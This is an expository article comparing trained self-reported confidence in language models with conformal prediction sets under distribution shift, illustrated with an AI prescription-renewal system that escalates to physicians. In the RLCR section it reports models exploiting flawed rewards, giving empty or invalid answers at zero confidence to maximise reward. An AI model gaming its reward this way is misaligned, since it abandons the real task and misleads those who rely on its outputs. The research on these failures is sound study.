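# Trained self-reported confidence versus conformal guarantees under distribution shift

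## Stated confidence, prediction sets and distribution shift

Uncertainty quantification is the part of statistics and machine learning that estimates how likely a prediction is to be wrong. With large language models, it is used to decide which outputs can take effect at once and which a person should see first. The two main approaches are to train the model to state a probability that its answer is right, and to leave the model unchanged and apply conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that turns the model's scores into a set of candidate answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. Either can work well on cases that resemble its training or calibration examples. Deployed systems also receive cases unlike those examples, which is known as distribution shift, and the two approaches then fail in different ways.

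Prescription renewals are a simple example of the decision. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), the state has allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions, but not to issue new ones. The company says it refers a request to a physician if there is any doubt. In its data, the system agreed with human doctors in more than 99% of cases, but that figure is an average, and any given request could be one on which they would disagree. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the pilot was still in its first phase in April 2026, with a licensed physician reviewing every refill.

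Suppose this review ends with the system drafting an approval. The system can send the approval to the pharmacy or escalate the request to a physician. Software can only choose to escalate once somebody has turned "any doubt" into a rule. Coding agents face the same choice. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, as tasks become more complex, Anthropic's coding agent stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it.

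*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) defines verbalized confidence as a probability of being right that the model writes in its response. The renewal system would draft its approval and add "80%". The clinic would pick a cut-off, perhaps 90%, and send any draft with a lower stated confidence to a physician.

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of a stated confidence. It uses past requests with known right decisions to compute a threshold for including an answer, so that the sets contain the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. The set might hold only "approve" for an easy request, but both "approve" and "order a blood test first" for a harder one. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule to turn such sets into decisions. The system acts if the set holds one answer, gives a person the shortlist if it holds several, and sends the case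 to full manual review if it is empty. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) had earlier applied much the same rule to a robot. When told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, with a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, the robot asks which one if both remain in the set.

### Scoring a stated probability

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated probabilities and the rate at which its answers turn out right. A model that states 80% confidence on each of 100 questions but gets 62 right is overconfident by 18 percentage points.

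Expected calibration error (ECE) generalises that gap. It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, giving fuller bins more weight. Here there is only one bin, and the ECE is 0.18. A model that stated 44% and got the same 62 right would also score 0.18, because the absolute value doesn't show the direction of the error. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy. The 11 models tested averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but they were not always overconfident. On the hardest questions of a test about life expectancy, they stated 34.2% on average when the true chance was 9.6%, while on easy science questions most of them were underconfident. If confidence falls more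 slowly than accuracy as questions get harder, a shift towards harder cases is enough to produce overconfidence.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. In the example, each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64, for an average of 0.268. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Because all 100 answers have the same confidence, the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

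If the model instead states its average accuracy, 62%, every time, its ECE drops to zero, but the clinic gains nothing because any cut-off will escalate either every case or none. Finlay and colleagues give this as the reason not to rely on ECE alone. A model that states 90% on 50 of the cases and gets 45 right, then states 34% on the other 50 and gets 17 right, also has 62 right answers and zero ECE. But the clinic can let this model act on the first 50 cases, with five errors, and send the other 50, where it makes 33 errors, to a physician.

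| What the model states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0.18 | 0.268 | 0.50 |
| 62% every time | 0 | 0.236 | 0.50 |
| 90% on half the questions, 34% on the rest | 0 | 0.157 | 0.80 |

The Brier score identifies the useful model, but it is hard to compare across tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models tested had higher (worse) scores. That probably does reflect badly on some of them, but a calibrated model can also score worse than the guesser. The model in the table that always states 62%, and is right 62% of the time, does so because outcomes near even odds are the hardest to predict. A Brier score may therefore rise after a shift only because accuracy has moved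 towards a half, with calibration intact.

### What a prediction set promises

Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022), the standard introduction to the subject, stresses that the coverage guarantee holds however bad the model's probabilities are. Bad probabilities make the sets large and useless, but they still contain the right answer at the chosen rate.

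The guarantee does require exchangeability. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines a list of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Less formally, if someone shuffled the new case in among the calibration cases, no statistical feature would identify it. The new case is then no more likely to fit badly than any calibration case, and the calibration cases show how often a bad fit occurs. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution, as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). It still fails if the clinic calibrates on young patients in a city and then opens the service to nursing homes.

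Even when the condition holds, coverage is guaranteed only on average across cases, not for each one. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, coverage is exactly 90%, but the guarantee is worthless to group B. The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration examples, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), so a clinic that calibrates once may get coverage slightly above or below its target. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates put typical coverage between 88% and 92%.

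A system that uses prediction sets to decide when to act acts alone only when the set has one answer. Wang and colleagues warn that coverage does not guarantee the accuracy of these one-answer sets. Suppose that 100 requests produce 60 one-answer sets and 40 longer ones, and that ten sets lack the right answer. All ten could be one-answer sets, in which case the system would be right in only 50 of the 60 cases it handles alone, or 83%. The clinic as a whole would still be right 90% of the time if the physician always picked correctly from the 40 longer sets. The guarantee of task success that Ren and colleagues prove also covers the system and human together, and it assumes that the human's help is accurate.

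Calibrated probabilities let an operator limit the error rate among the decisions a system makes unsupervised. If answers stated at 90% are right 90% of the time, and the same holds for every higher figure, then letting the system act alone only at 90% or above keeps errors among those actions to about one in ten or fewer. For most operators this is more useful than a conformal guarantee, but nothing in the training proves that the model will be calibrated.

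### Covariate shift and concept shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a tool that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Its makers calibrate it on equal numbers of infants and adults, but hospitals then use it on a population that is 95% adult, although a given scan still indicates the same disease.

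Tibshirani and colleagues measured how much such a change can reduce coverage on a small engineering problem, predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections. They built conformal intervals (the equivalent of sets when the answer is a number) with a target of 90% coverage. Average coverage was 90.2% on ordinary test data, but fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test data to favour certain inputs.

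Some writers use "covariate shift" more loosely. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), includes the appearance of new classes of object. The narrower definition is more useful here because the standard conformal correction depends on the relation between inputs and answers staying fixed.

Concept shift is a change in that relation. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) studies predictions of whether cancer will return, where both kinds of shift occur. Hospitals treat different mixes of patients, which is covariate shift. They may also follow different standards of care, so that two patients with identical records have different chances of recurrence, which is concept shift. In the renewal example, a new safety warning about a drug could make a previously correct approval wrong, even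 if the request is unchanged. Language models are also exposed to concept shift. As the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes, large general-purpose models typically learn from a fixed corpus, and the right answers can change after that corpus closes.

### Four questions about degradation

A system degrades gracefully if it gets worse gradually and in ways its users can tolerate. For a system that must act or escalate, this loose term covers four questions, and a method can do well on some and badly on others.

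Under distribution shift, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy can widen. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces a 2019 experiment on older kinds of neural network, in which ECE rose as the test inputs were corrupted more severely, whichever method of estimating uncertainty was used. Conformal prediction can instead fall short of its promised coverage, as it did by eight points in the wing-section example. These losses are in different units, so an ECE of 0.08 and a coverage shortfall of eight points need not do the same harm. The fairest common measure is probably the number of wrong actions that no person reviewed.

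The direction of the error can matter more than its size. An underconfident prescription-renewal system wastes physicians' time, while an overconfident one sends out wrong prescriptions unchecked. Valdenegro-Toro calls overconfidence the worst case because it gives a false sense of security, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider modest underconfidence preferable in most deployments. Conformal methods can also err in either direction. In an example from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), coverage falls below its target when outcomes grow more variable over time and rises above it when they grow less variable.

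ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and coverage all require labels, meaning the right answers. In deployment, labels often arrive late and may come mainly from escalated cases, since those are the ones a person has reviewed. Without labels, an operator can still monitor the inputs for shift. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a conformal outlier detector that learns from unlabelled examples of normal inputs and limits the share of normal inputs it flags by mistake. Such a detector might catch covariate shift, but it cannot catch pure concept shift, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines as a change in the labelling while the distribution of inputs stays the same.

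A method's reliability has to be weighed against how many cases it escalates to a person. A set that lists every possible answer has perfect coverage, and a model that always states 5% confidence will never act wrongly on its own, but both escalate every case. Wang and colleagues show a less extreme version of this trade-off in a study where several language models debated exam questions. A system that acted whenever the models agreed never escalated, and in the worst subject 32.1% of its answers were wrong. With a 95% coverage target, the conformal sets did not narrow to one answer in 81.9% of the cases where the models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer, so those cases would have gone to a person. Many cases that the models had answered correctly would also have been escalated. Simple cut-offs on the top probability caught about as many of the errors, so the case for conformal sets rests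 largely on their guarantee and how much of it still holds after a shift.

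## The case for training models to state their confidence

A model trained to state its confidence doesn't need a list of candidate answers, which helps when the output is a program or a treatment plan instead of one of four options. The operator also doesn't have to collect fresh calibration data for each new kind of request. The training comes with no guarantee, so the case for it depends on the empirical claim that a model which learns to judge its answers on some subjects keeps much of that ability on others and loses the rest gradually.

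### The 2022 experiments

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) gave what they believed was the first demonstration of a language model stating calibrated probabilities about its own answers. They measured how often OpenAI's GPT-3, which was bad at arithmetic, solved each of many types of addition and subtraction problem. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further, on about 10,000 examples) to write that success rate after each answer. The labels were crude, since an easy problem of a generally hard type got a low number. The fine-tuning changed only the stated confidence, not the answers.

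The test used two sets of arithmetic questions that differed from the training problems. Questions in the first set had many right answers, such as naming a prime number below 100. GPT-3's median accuracy on these was 65%, against 21% on the training problems, so a model that repeated its confidence levels from training would have been far too underconfident. The fine-tuned model had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for always stating the one confidence that worked best in training and 0.374 for using the probability that GPT-3 assigned to the words of its answer. On the second set, multiplication and division, the fine-tuned model's stated confidence did no better than the constant confidence (0.155 against 0.153), and the word probabilities beat both with 0.104. Only the first set supports the claim about transfer, and the model was still underconfident on it.

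Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested wider changes of subject. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained a model to predict, from the question alone, what share of its answers would be right. They added an output layer for this prediction because early attempts to have the model write it out had brought no major gains. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions. With no further training, the AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on Python programming, 0.62 on school maths problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage.

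Calibration transferred less well than ranking. The model was mostly underconfident on the new tasks, and on the last-word task its predictions were uniformly low. Training on four kinds of task instead of one raised the AUROC to 0.75 on the school maths problems, which were still new to the model, but made it overconfident on them instead of underconfident. If a shift preserves the ranking but not the calibration, a clinic's riskiest approvals still get the lowest confidence, but a 90% cut-off no longer limits errors to one in ten.

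Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the models were far weaker than today's and training methods have changed. Lin and colleagues considered their own method less principled than the approach later work adopted, which was reinforcement learning with a reward based on a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives the best average score when the stated probability equals the true one.

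### The RLCR reward

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a secure answer, and a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward and called the result RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

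*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. A right answer stated at 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. A wrong answer earns −0.64 if stated at 80% and −0.01 if stated at 10%.

Suppose now that an answer has a probability *p* of being right. It earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and −*q*² otherwise, so the average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

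The stated confidence appears only in the last square, which is smallest when *q* = *p*. The average reward is therefore highest, at *p*², when the model states the true probability. Because *p*² rises with *p*, a model choosing between two answers earns more by giving the one more likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average if the model states 80%, 0.60 if it states 100% and 0.55 if it states 50%. These differences are small, and an error of five points lowers the average reward by only 0.0025, so the reward does little to correct small calibration errors.

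The correctness term is essential. Without it, the best average reward is −*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues removed the term when training a model that had already learned to answer well. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero.

Even with the correctness term added back, some proper scoring rules can reward a surely wrong answer more than one that might be right. Log loss, which is also proper, penalizes a right answer by −ln *q* and a wrong one by −ln(1 − *q*). If it replaces the Brier term, the best average reward is *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). An answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a surely wrong answer stated at 0% confidence earns 0.

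| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness and Brier term | Brier term alone | Correctness and log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With log loss, a prescription-renewal system with less than about a 65% chance of being right would score higher by drafting a decision it was certain was wrong than by trying to get it right. Giving correctness more weight lowers this threshold but never removes it, because log loss has no upper limit.

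Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy task where a model saw up to five draws from five options and had to predict the next. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer with zero confidence. Under log loss, the model gave the invalid answer nearly every time and got nothing right. With the Brier term, it kept guessing, was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On real questions, the log-loss version did not fall back on invalid answers in this way, and its accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for the Brier version. Log loss therefore does not always cause the failure, but there is little reason to keep its bad incentive when the Brier term is as simple.

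The real questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. The training data left out one of these paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model could not reliably answer many of them. On the standard test questions, ECE was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. Most of the gain came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

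The derivation identifies the best policy on the training questions but does not show that training finds it, and other methods built on the same mathematics have had uneven results. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. It minimises the average squared error across the confidences from 0 to 100, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. The paper proves that this average is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number closest to the true chance of success. On HotpotQA, the training cut ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model.

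Accuracy can still suffer, despite the *p*² result. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained several models on mathematics with both rewards. One Qwen model was right 54.8% of the time with RLCR and 56.9% after ordinary training. For a Llama model, the figures were 52.1% and 59.5%.

The paper's own method has the model state a second confidence, in its reasoning. It penalises a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered more than half of the Llama model's lost accuracy. However, the reward no longer favours the true probability, although the paper presents the method as an improvement in calibration. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the formula gives the highest average reward to a model that states about 69% for an answer with an 80% chance of being right. An operator who fears overconfidence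 might accept that.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

In RLCR, the model states its confidence once, after the answer. Finlay and colleagues argue that it should also state its confidence before reasoning, because it has different information at that point. Before reasoning, it has only the question, so the sensible estimate is how often it would solve such a question. Afterwards, it also has a specific chain of reasoning and answer, which may contain a visible mistake.

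CALIBER has the model state its confidence before and after reasoning, and sets a different target for each. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right five times. The confidence stated before reasoning should be 62.5% in all eight attempts. The confidence stated afterwards should be 100% in the five right attempts and 0% in the three wrong ones, or as close to those values as the model's ability to distinguish right from wrong attempts allows. The reward is the sum of four equally weighted parts: one for a right answer, one for the required format, and one for each of the two confidences. Each confidence scores 1 minus its squared distance from its target.

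Training everything at once made the first confidence collapse to a handful of values. The algorithm learns by comparing eight attempts at the same question, and all eight share the same target for the first confidence. If the model states nearly the same number each time, the rewards for that number barely differ, and the larger differences in the other rewards outweigh them. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training the first confidence alone for 400 of the 500 training steps for their 7-billion-parameter model and 100 for their 30-billion-parameter one.

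On mathematics problems like those in training, the smaller model had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR. For the larger model, the figures were closer, at 0.022 and 0.029. It is less clear that matching the targets explains the gain, because swapping the two targets slightly improved the smaller model's ECE on these problems, to 0.024, but raised the larger model's to 0.087. The advantage of matched targets was more consistent on unfamiliar tasks.

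There is a statistical reason to expect mixed results when comparing single outcomes with the success rate as training targets. The success rate is the average of many single outcomes, so the best value for confidence stated before answering is the same under either target, though the success rate is less noisy. The choice matters more for confidence stated after answering, because training a model to state the success rate at that point doesn't reward it for lowering its confidence when it notices a mistake.

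How much there is to notice also depends on the task. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) forced a model that predicts news events to answer without reasoning. Its stated confidence barely changed (the rank correlation between confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90), and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points. A second confidence may add little in such a task, but it should add more in a long calculation, where a mistake halfway through can spoil the result.

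### Why the ability might transfer

If a model's internal state differs between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong, and the difference is similar across medicine, history and mathematics, confidence training could teach the model to base its stated confidence on that difference. This would still work on subjects absent from the training. If the training instead taught the model which medical questions tend to be hard, it would help little in history.

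The first part of this argument has good support. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used probes to study models that had received no calibration training. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) without changing the model. In a Qwen model, one direction among the activations tracked how often the model would answer a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. Another direction tracked the model's stated confidence. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so the stated confidence reflected little of the information about accuracy that the activations contained.

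Miao and Ungar call this a failure of readout, which helps the case for training because connecting words to an existing signal should be easier than creating the signal. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues had earlier brought GPT-3 close to the calibration of its fine-tuned version with 50 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. But Miao and Ungar's finding equally supports leaving the model alone and reading the signal with a probe. They also found that when the untrained models solved a problem and rated their confidence in the same response, the directions for confidence and accuracy went from weakly aligned to opposed. RLCR uses that combined format, so its training has to overcome this tendency.

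It is less certain that the signal of correctness is the same across subjects. Miao and Ungar used mathematics questions to find a direction in the activations, and adding it also raised or lowered stated confidence on trivia and general knowledge. This shows that the mechanism for expressing confidence is general, but it leaves open whether the signal of correctness is too. Sarfati and colleagues tested this more directly by training a probe to recognise correct forecasts and then applying it to questions from other news sources. The probe's ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.064 on sports and to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. The model's stated confidence did worse on all three, but the probe's decline shows that reading the activations directly does not avoid distribution shift.

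The signal might also reflect how hard a question is in general rather than the model's own chance of success. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture but different training data, using only trivia questions that exactly one of them answered correctly. If each model had learned only which questions are hard, it should not have predicted a higher chance of success on the questions it could answer itself. Both models did, but by only six or seven percentage points. They had probably learned mostly general difficulty, with some self-knowledge.

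Another test is more encouraging. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, a model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the model had been trained only on questions without accompanying text. A fixed estimate of each topic's difficulty would not produce that change. This suggests that a renewal system's confidence could respond to a missing blood test or a newly attached record, not only to the name of the drug.

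Calibration training might still damage the internal signal, or teach the model to rely on something else. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model trained with DCPO, a method that rewards confidence separately from reasoning. They trained a probe on about 4,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 580 attempts at problems from the American AIME and AMC competitions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.929, while the best alternative, based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its response, reached 0.865. Stated confidence scored no higher than that alternative. After calibration training, the activations therefore still contained information about correctness on unfamiliar problems, some of which was missing from the model's stated confidence.

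The order was reversed for calibration, where stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125 after a statistical adjustment, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. However, the test shifted only to harder mathematics, not to another subject, and the problems used to train the probe overlapped with the model's own training data. For that reason, Sarfati and colleagues warn against concluding that calibration training leaves the model's internal representations unchanged.

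None of this proves that RLCR works by connecting words to the signal. Damani and colleagues guess at three reasons why their method helps on unfamiliar tasks: the representations are shared, writing about uncertainty prompts useful reflection, and the model has to keep revising its confidence as its accuracy improves during training. Their linear probe, fitted to the final layer of an ordinary reasoning model, had an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA, while RLCR reached 0.69. The choice of layer may explain the probe's weak result, since the forecasting model's signal was strongest in its middle-to-late layers.

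### The objection that stated confidence is imitated text

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, reject training models to state their confidence. All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio, and they argue for a rival class of models trained on numerical records. They point out that when a language model is asked how confident it is, its answer is simply more text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. They conclude that calibration has to come from outside the model, for instance from a conformal procedure.

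This is largely fair as a description of models without calibration training. The ordinary reasoning model that Damani and colleagues trained gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, and Miao and Ungar found that stated confidence had little to do with the internal accuracy signal. But RLCR rewards a model according to whether its own answer was right, not for sounding like a person, and the same could be done with any task whose outcome a program can check, including tasks carried out by agents. Lin and colleagues chose arithmetic partly because GPT-3's strengths and weaknesses there were so unlike a person's that copying human expressions of doubt would not have produced calibrated numbers.

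They did concede that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated individual, and some of their results look like imitation. The fine-tuned GPT-3 seemed to state only percentages it had seen in training. Li and colleagues found newer models more flexible. They trained the models on percentages, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. These words still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the words produced by competing methods. This is hard to explain if the models had only memorised which number to print.

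A more serious worry is that a model learns shortcuts from its own successes and failures. Lin and colleagues tested for this by fitting a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the type of operation and the number format. On the questions with many right answers, its Brier score was 0.297, close to the fine-tuned GPT-3's 0.290. On multiplication and division it did clearly worse than GPT-3, scoring 0.177 against 0.127. Shortcuts could therefore account for much of GPT-3's performance on the first set but not on the second. A renewal system might similarly learn that requests for common drugs are usually safe to approve. It could be well calibrated on the clinic's young city patients and still be overconfident in a nursing home, where the same drugs more often interact with others.

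## The case for conformal guarantees

The best argument for conformal methods is that users can check in advance whether the guarantee will apply. This is an advantage even where the methods' measured results are no better than those of a well-trained model. When a clinic extends its renewal system from young city patients to nursing homes, it cannot work out in advance whether the model's trained confidence will remain reliable, because nobody knows exactly what the model learned. But conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, a condition the clinic can compare with its plans, so it knows before the first nursing-home request arrives that the guarantee will no longer apply. It can then look for a version of the method with a weaker condition and check whether it has the information that version needs.

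### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a fixed model and some labelled calibration cases that the model did not see in training. For a language model trained on much of the internet, that may rule out public test questions. As Angelopoulos and Bates describe the procedure, the operator first chooses a nonconformity score, a number measuring how poorly a candidate answer fits the case, such as one minus the probability that the model gives the answer. The operator then computes this score for the right answer in each of *n* calibration cases, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the acceptable error rate. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

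Suppose the clinic has 99 calibration requests and wants 90% coverage, so α is 0.1. The position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th lowest score is 0.7, the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 85% to "approve", 10% to "order a blood test first" and 5% to "refuse", the set contains only "approve". If the probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, it contains the first two answers, and the request goes to a physician.

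The proof relies on ranks. The unknown score of the new request's right answer and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores in total. If the cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. It falls within the threshold exactly when it is among the 90 lowest, which has a probability of 90%. Under the same conditions, coverage with any number *n* of calibration scores lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

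The guarantee holds even for a bad model because the low probabilities it assigns to right answers in the calibration cases raise the threshold. Training requires the model to learn something about its own errors, whereas the conformal procedure only requires those errors to be as common and as severe in the new cases as in the calibration cases.

Later methods build on another way of writing the threshold. Each of the 99 calibration scores gets a weight of 1/100, and the last 1/100 goes to an imaginary score of infinity, which stands for the unknown score of the new case. The threshold is the lowest value with at least 90% of the weight at or below it. With only eight calibration cases, the infinite score would have a weight of 1/9, leaving the real scores with less than 90%. The threshold would then be infinite, and every set would contain every answer. The clinic would escalate all its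 requests, which is sensible with so few examples.

The choice of score does not affect average coverage, but it does affect which cases the sets cover. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely and easy groups too often. Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets, starts with the most likely answer and adds the next most likely until the total probability passes a threshold. The difference matters if a system acts alone whenever the set contains one answer. Suppose the model gives four answers probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. With the simple score and a threshold of 0.7, only the first answer qualifies, so the system acts on an answer with a probability of only 40%. With an adaptive threshold of 0.9, the set contains all four answers.

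### Reweighting for a different mix of cases

Covariate shift breaks the ranking argument because new cases no longer have the same chance of a high score as the calibration cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* illustrates this with two groups. For a numerical example, suppose 80% of the clinic's calibration requests came from city patients and 20% from nursing homes. The right answer's score exceeded 0.7 in 5% of the city requests and 30% of the nursing-home requests, or 10% overall, which gives the intended 90% coverage. If the service then expands until 80% of requests come from nursing homes, the share above 0.7 rises to 25% and coverage falls to 75%.

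Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced, corrects the threshold with the density ratio, meaning how much more common an input is in deployment than in the calibration data. Here the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a city request and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for one from a nursing home. If *w*(*x*) is the ratio for input *x*, then

weight on calibration score *i* = *w*(*x*ᵢ) / [*w*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*x*ₙ) + *w*(*x*)]

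weight on infinity = *w*(*x*) / [*w*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*x*ₙ) + *w*(*x*)]

where *x* is the new input. The threshold is again the lowest value with 90% of the weight at or below it. Nursing-home scores now have most of the weight, so the threshold rises.

This restores coverage because it accounts for how likely each request is to be the new one. If the new request were shuffled in among the calibration requests, exchangeability would make every request equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, a nursing-home request is 16 times as likely as a city request to be the new one. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the ranking argument still works with these unequal odds, so the full guarantee returns provided that the clinic knows the ratio, the same request still has the same right answer, and every kind of input in deployment could also have appeared in the calibration data.

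The weight on infinity now depends on how unfamiliar the new case is. With 20 nursing-home requests among 100 calibration cases, a new nursing-home request puts 4/104, or 3.8%, of the weight on infinity. If the calibration data held only two such requests, their ratio would be 0.8/0.02 = 40, and a new one would put 40/140, or 29%, on infinity. Because that exceeds 10%, the set would contain every answer. The clinic would escalate all nursing-home requests until it had more examples, even without a rule about nursing homes.

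The effective sample size, a common measure of how much evidence remains, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The 100 calibration cases provide about as much evidence as 31 equally weighted ones in the first example, and about three in the second. In the wing-section experiment, the correct weights raised average coverage from 82.2% under the shift to 90.8%. Coverage varied more between repetitions than it had without a shift, and Tibshirani and colleagues found that the smaller effective sample size explained all the extra variation.

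### When the density ratio is unknown

The clinic would have to estimate the ratio, for example by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier assigns an input a probability *p* of coming from deployment, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) are proportional to the density ratio, and the constant cancels out of the weights. This requires requests from the nursing homes but not the right answers to them, so the clinic could do it before any physician had reviewed a case.

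When Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the ratios in the wing-section experiment, average coverage was 91.0% with both classifiers they tried. The test was fairly easy because there were only five input variables and the shift had exactly the mathematical form that one of the classifiers assumes. Even so, the other classifier sometimes gave a probability of 100% that an input came from the shifted data, which implies an infinite weight, so they had to cap its probabilities at 99%.

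Errors in the ratio reduce coverage. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) cites an earlier proof that the expected loss of coverage is at most the average absolute error in the weights, and explains why this error can be large even after a modest shift. Suppose that 5% of new requests concern a condition found in one in 1,000 calibration requests, while the other 95% have the same mix as before. The ratio for that condition is about 51, so a few calibration cases can move the threshold a lot.

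Wang and Goel cap the ratio while estimating it, and raise the coverage target to compensate. With a cap of 10, the weight lost in this example is 0.001 × 41, or about four percentage points, so the clinic would aim for 94% coverage instead of 90%. It can estimate the lost weight without labels, because the true ratios average 1 over the calibration distribution, and the lost weight is 1 minus the average of the capped ratios. The method still needs a family of candidate ratios that includes the true one or one close to it.

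Extreme ratios may also do less harm than their size suggests. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) examines how far coverage might fall below the target with one particular calibration set. The answer depends on how much the ratios vary and on their average in the part of the deployment population where they are highest (the top tenth, for a 90% target), not on the largest ratio. The guarantee can therefore remain largely intact even if a very rare kind of patient has a very high ratio.

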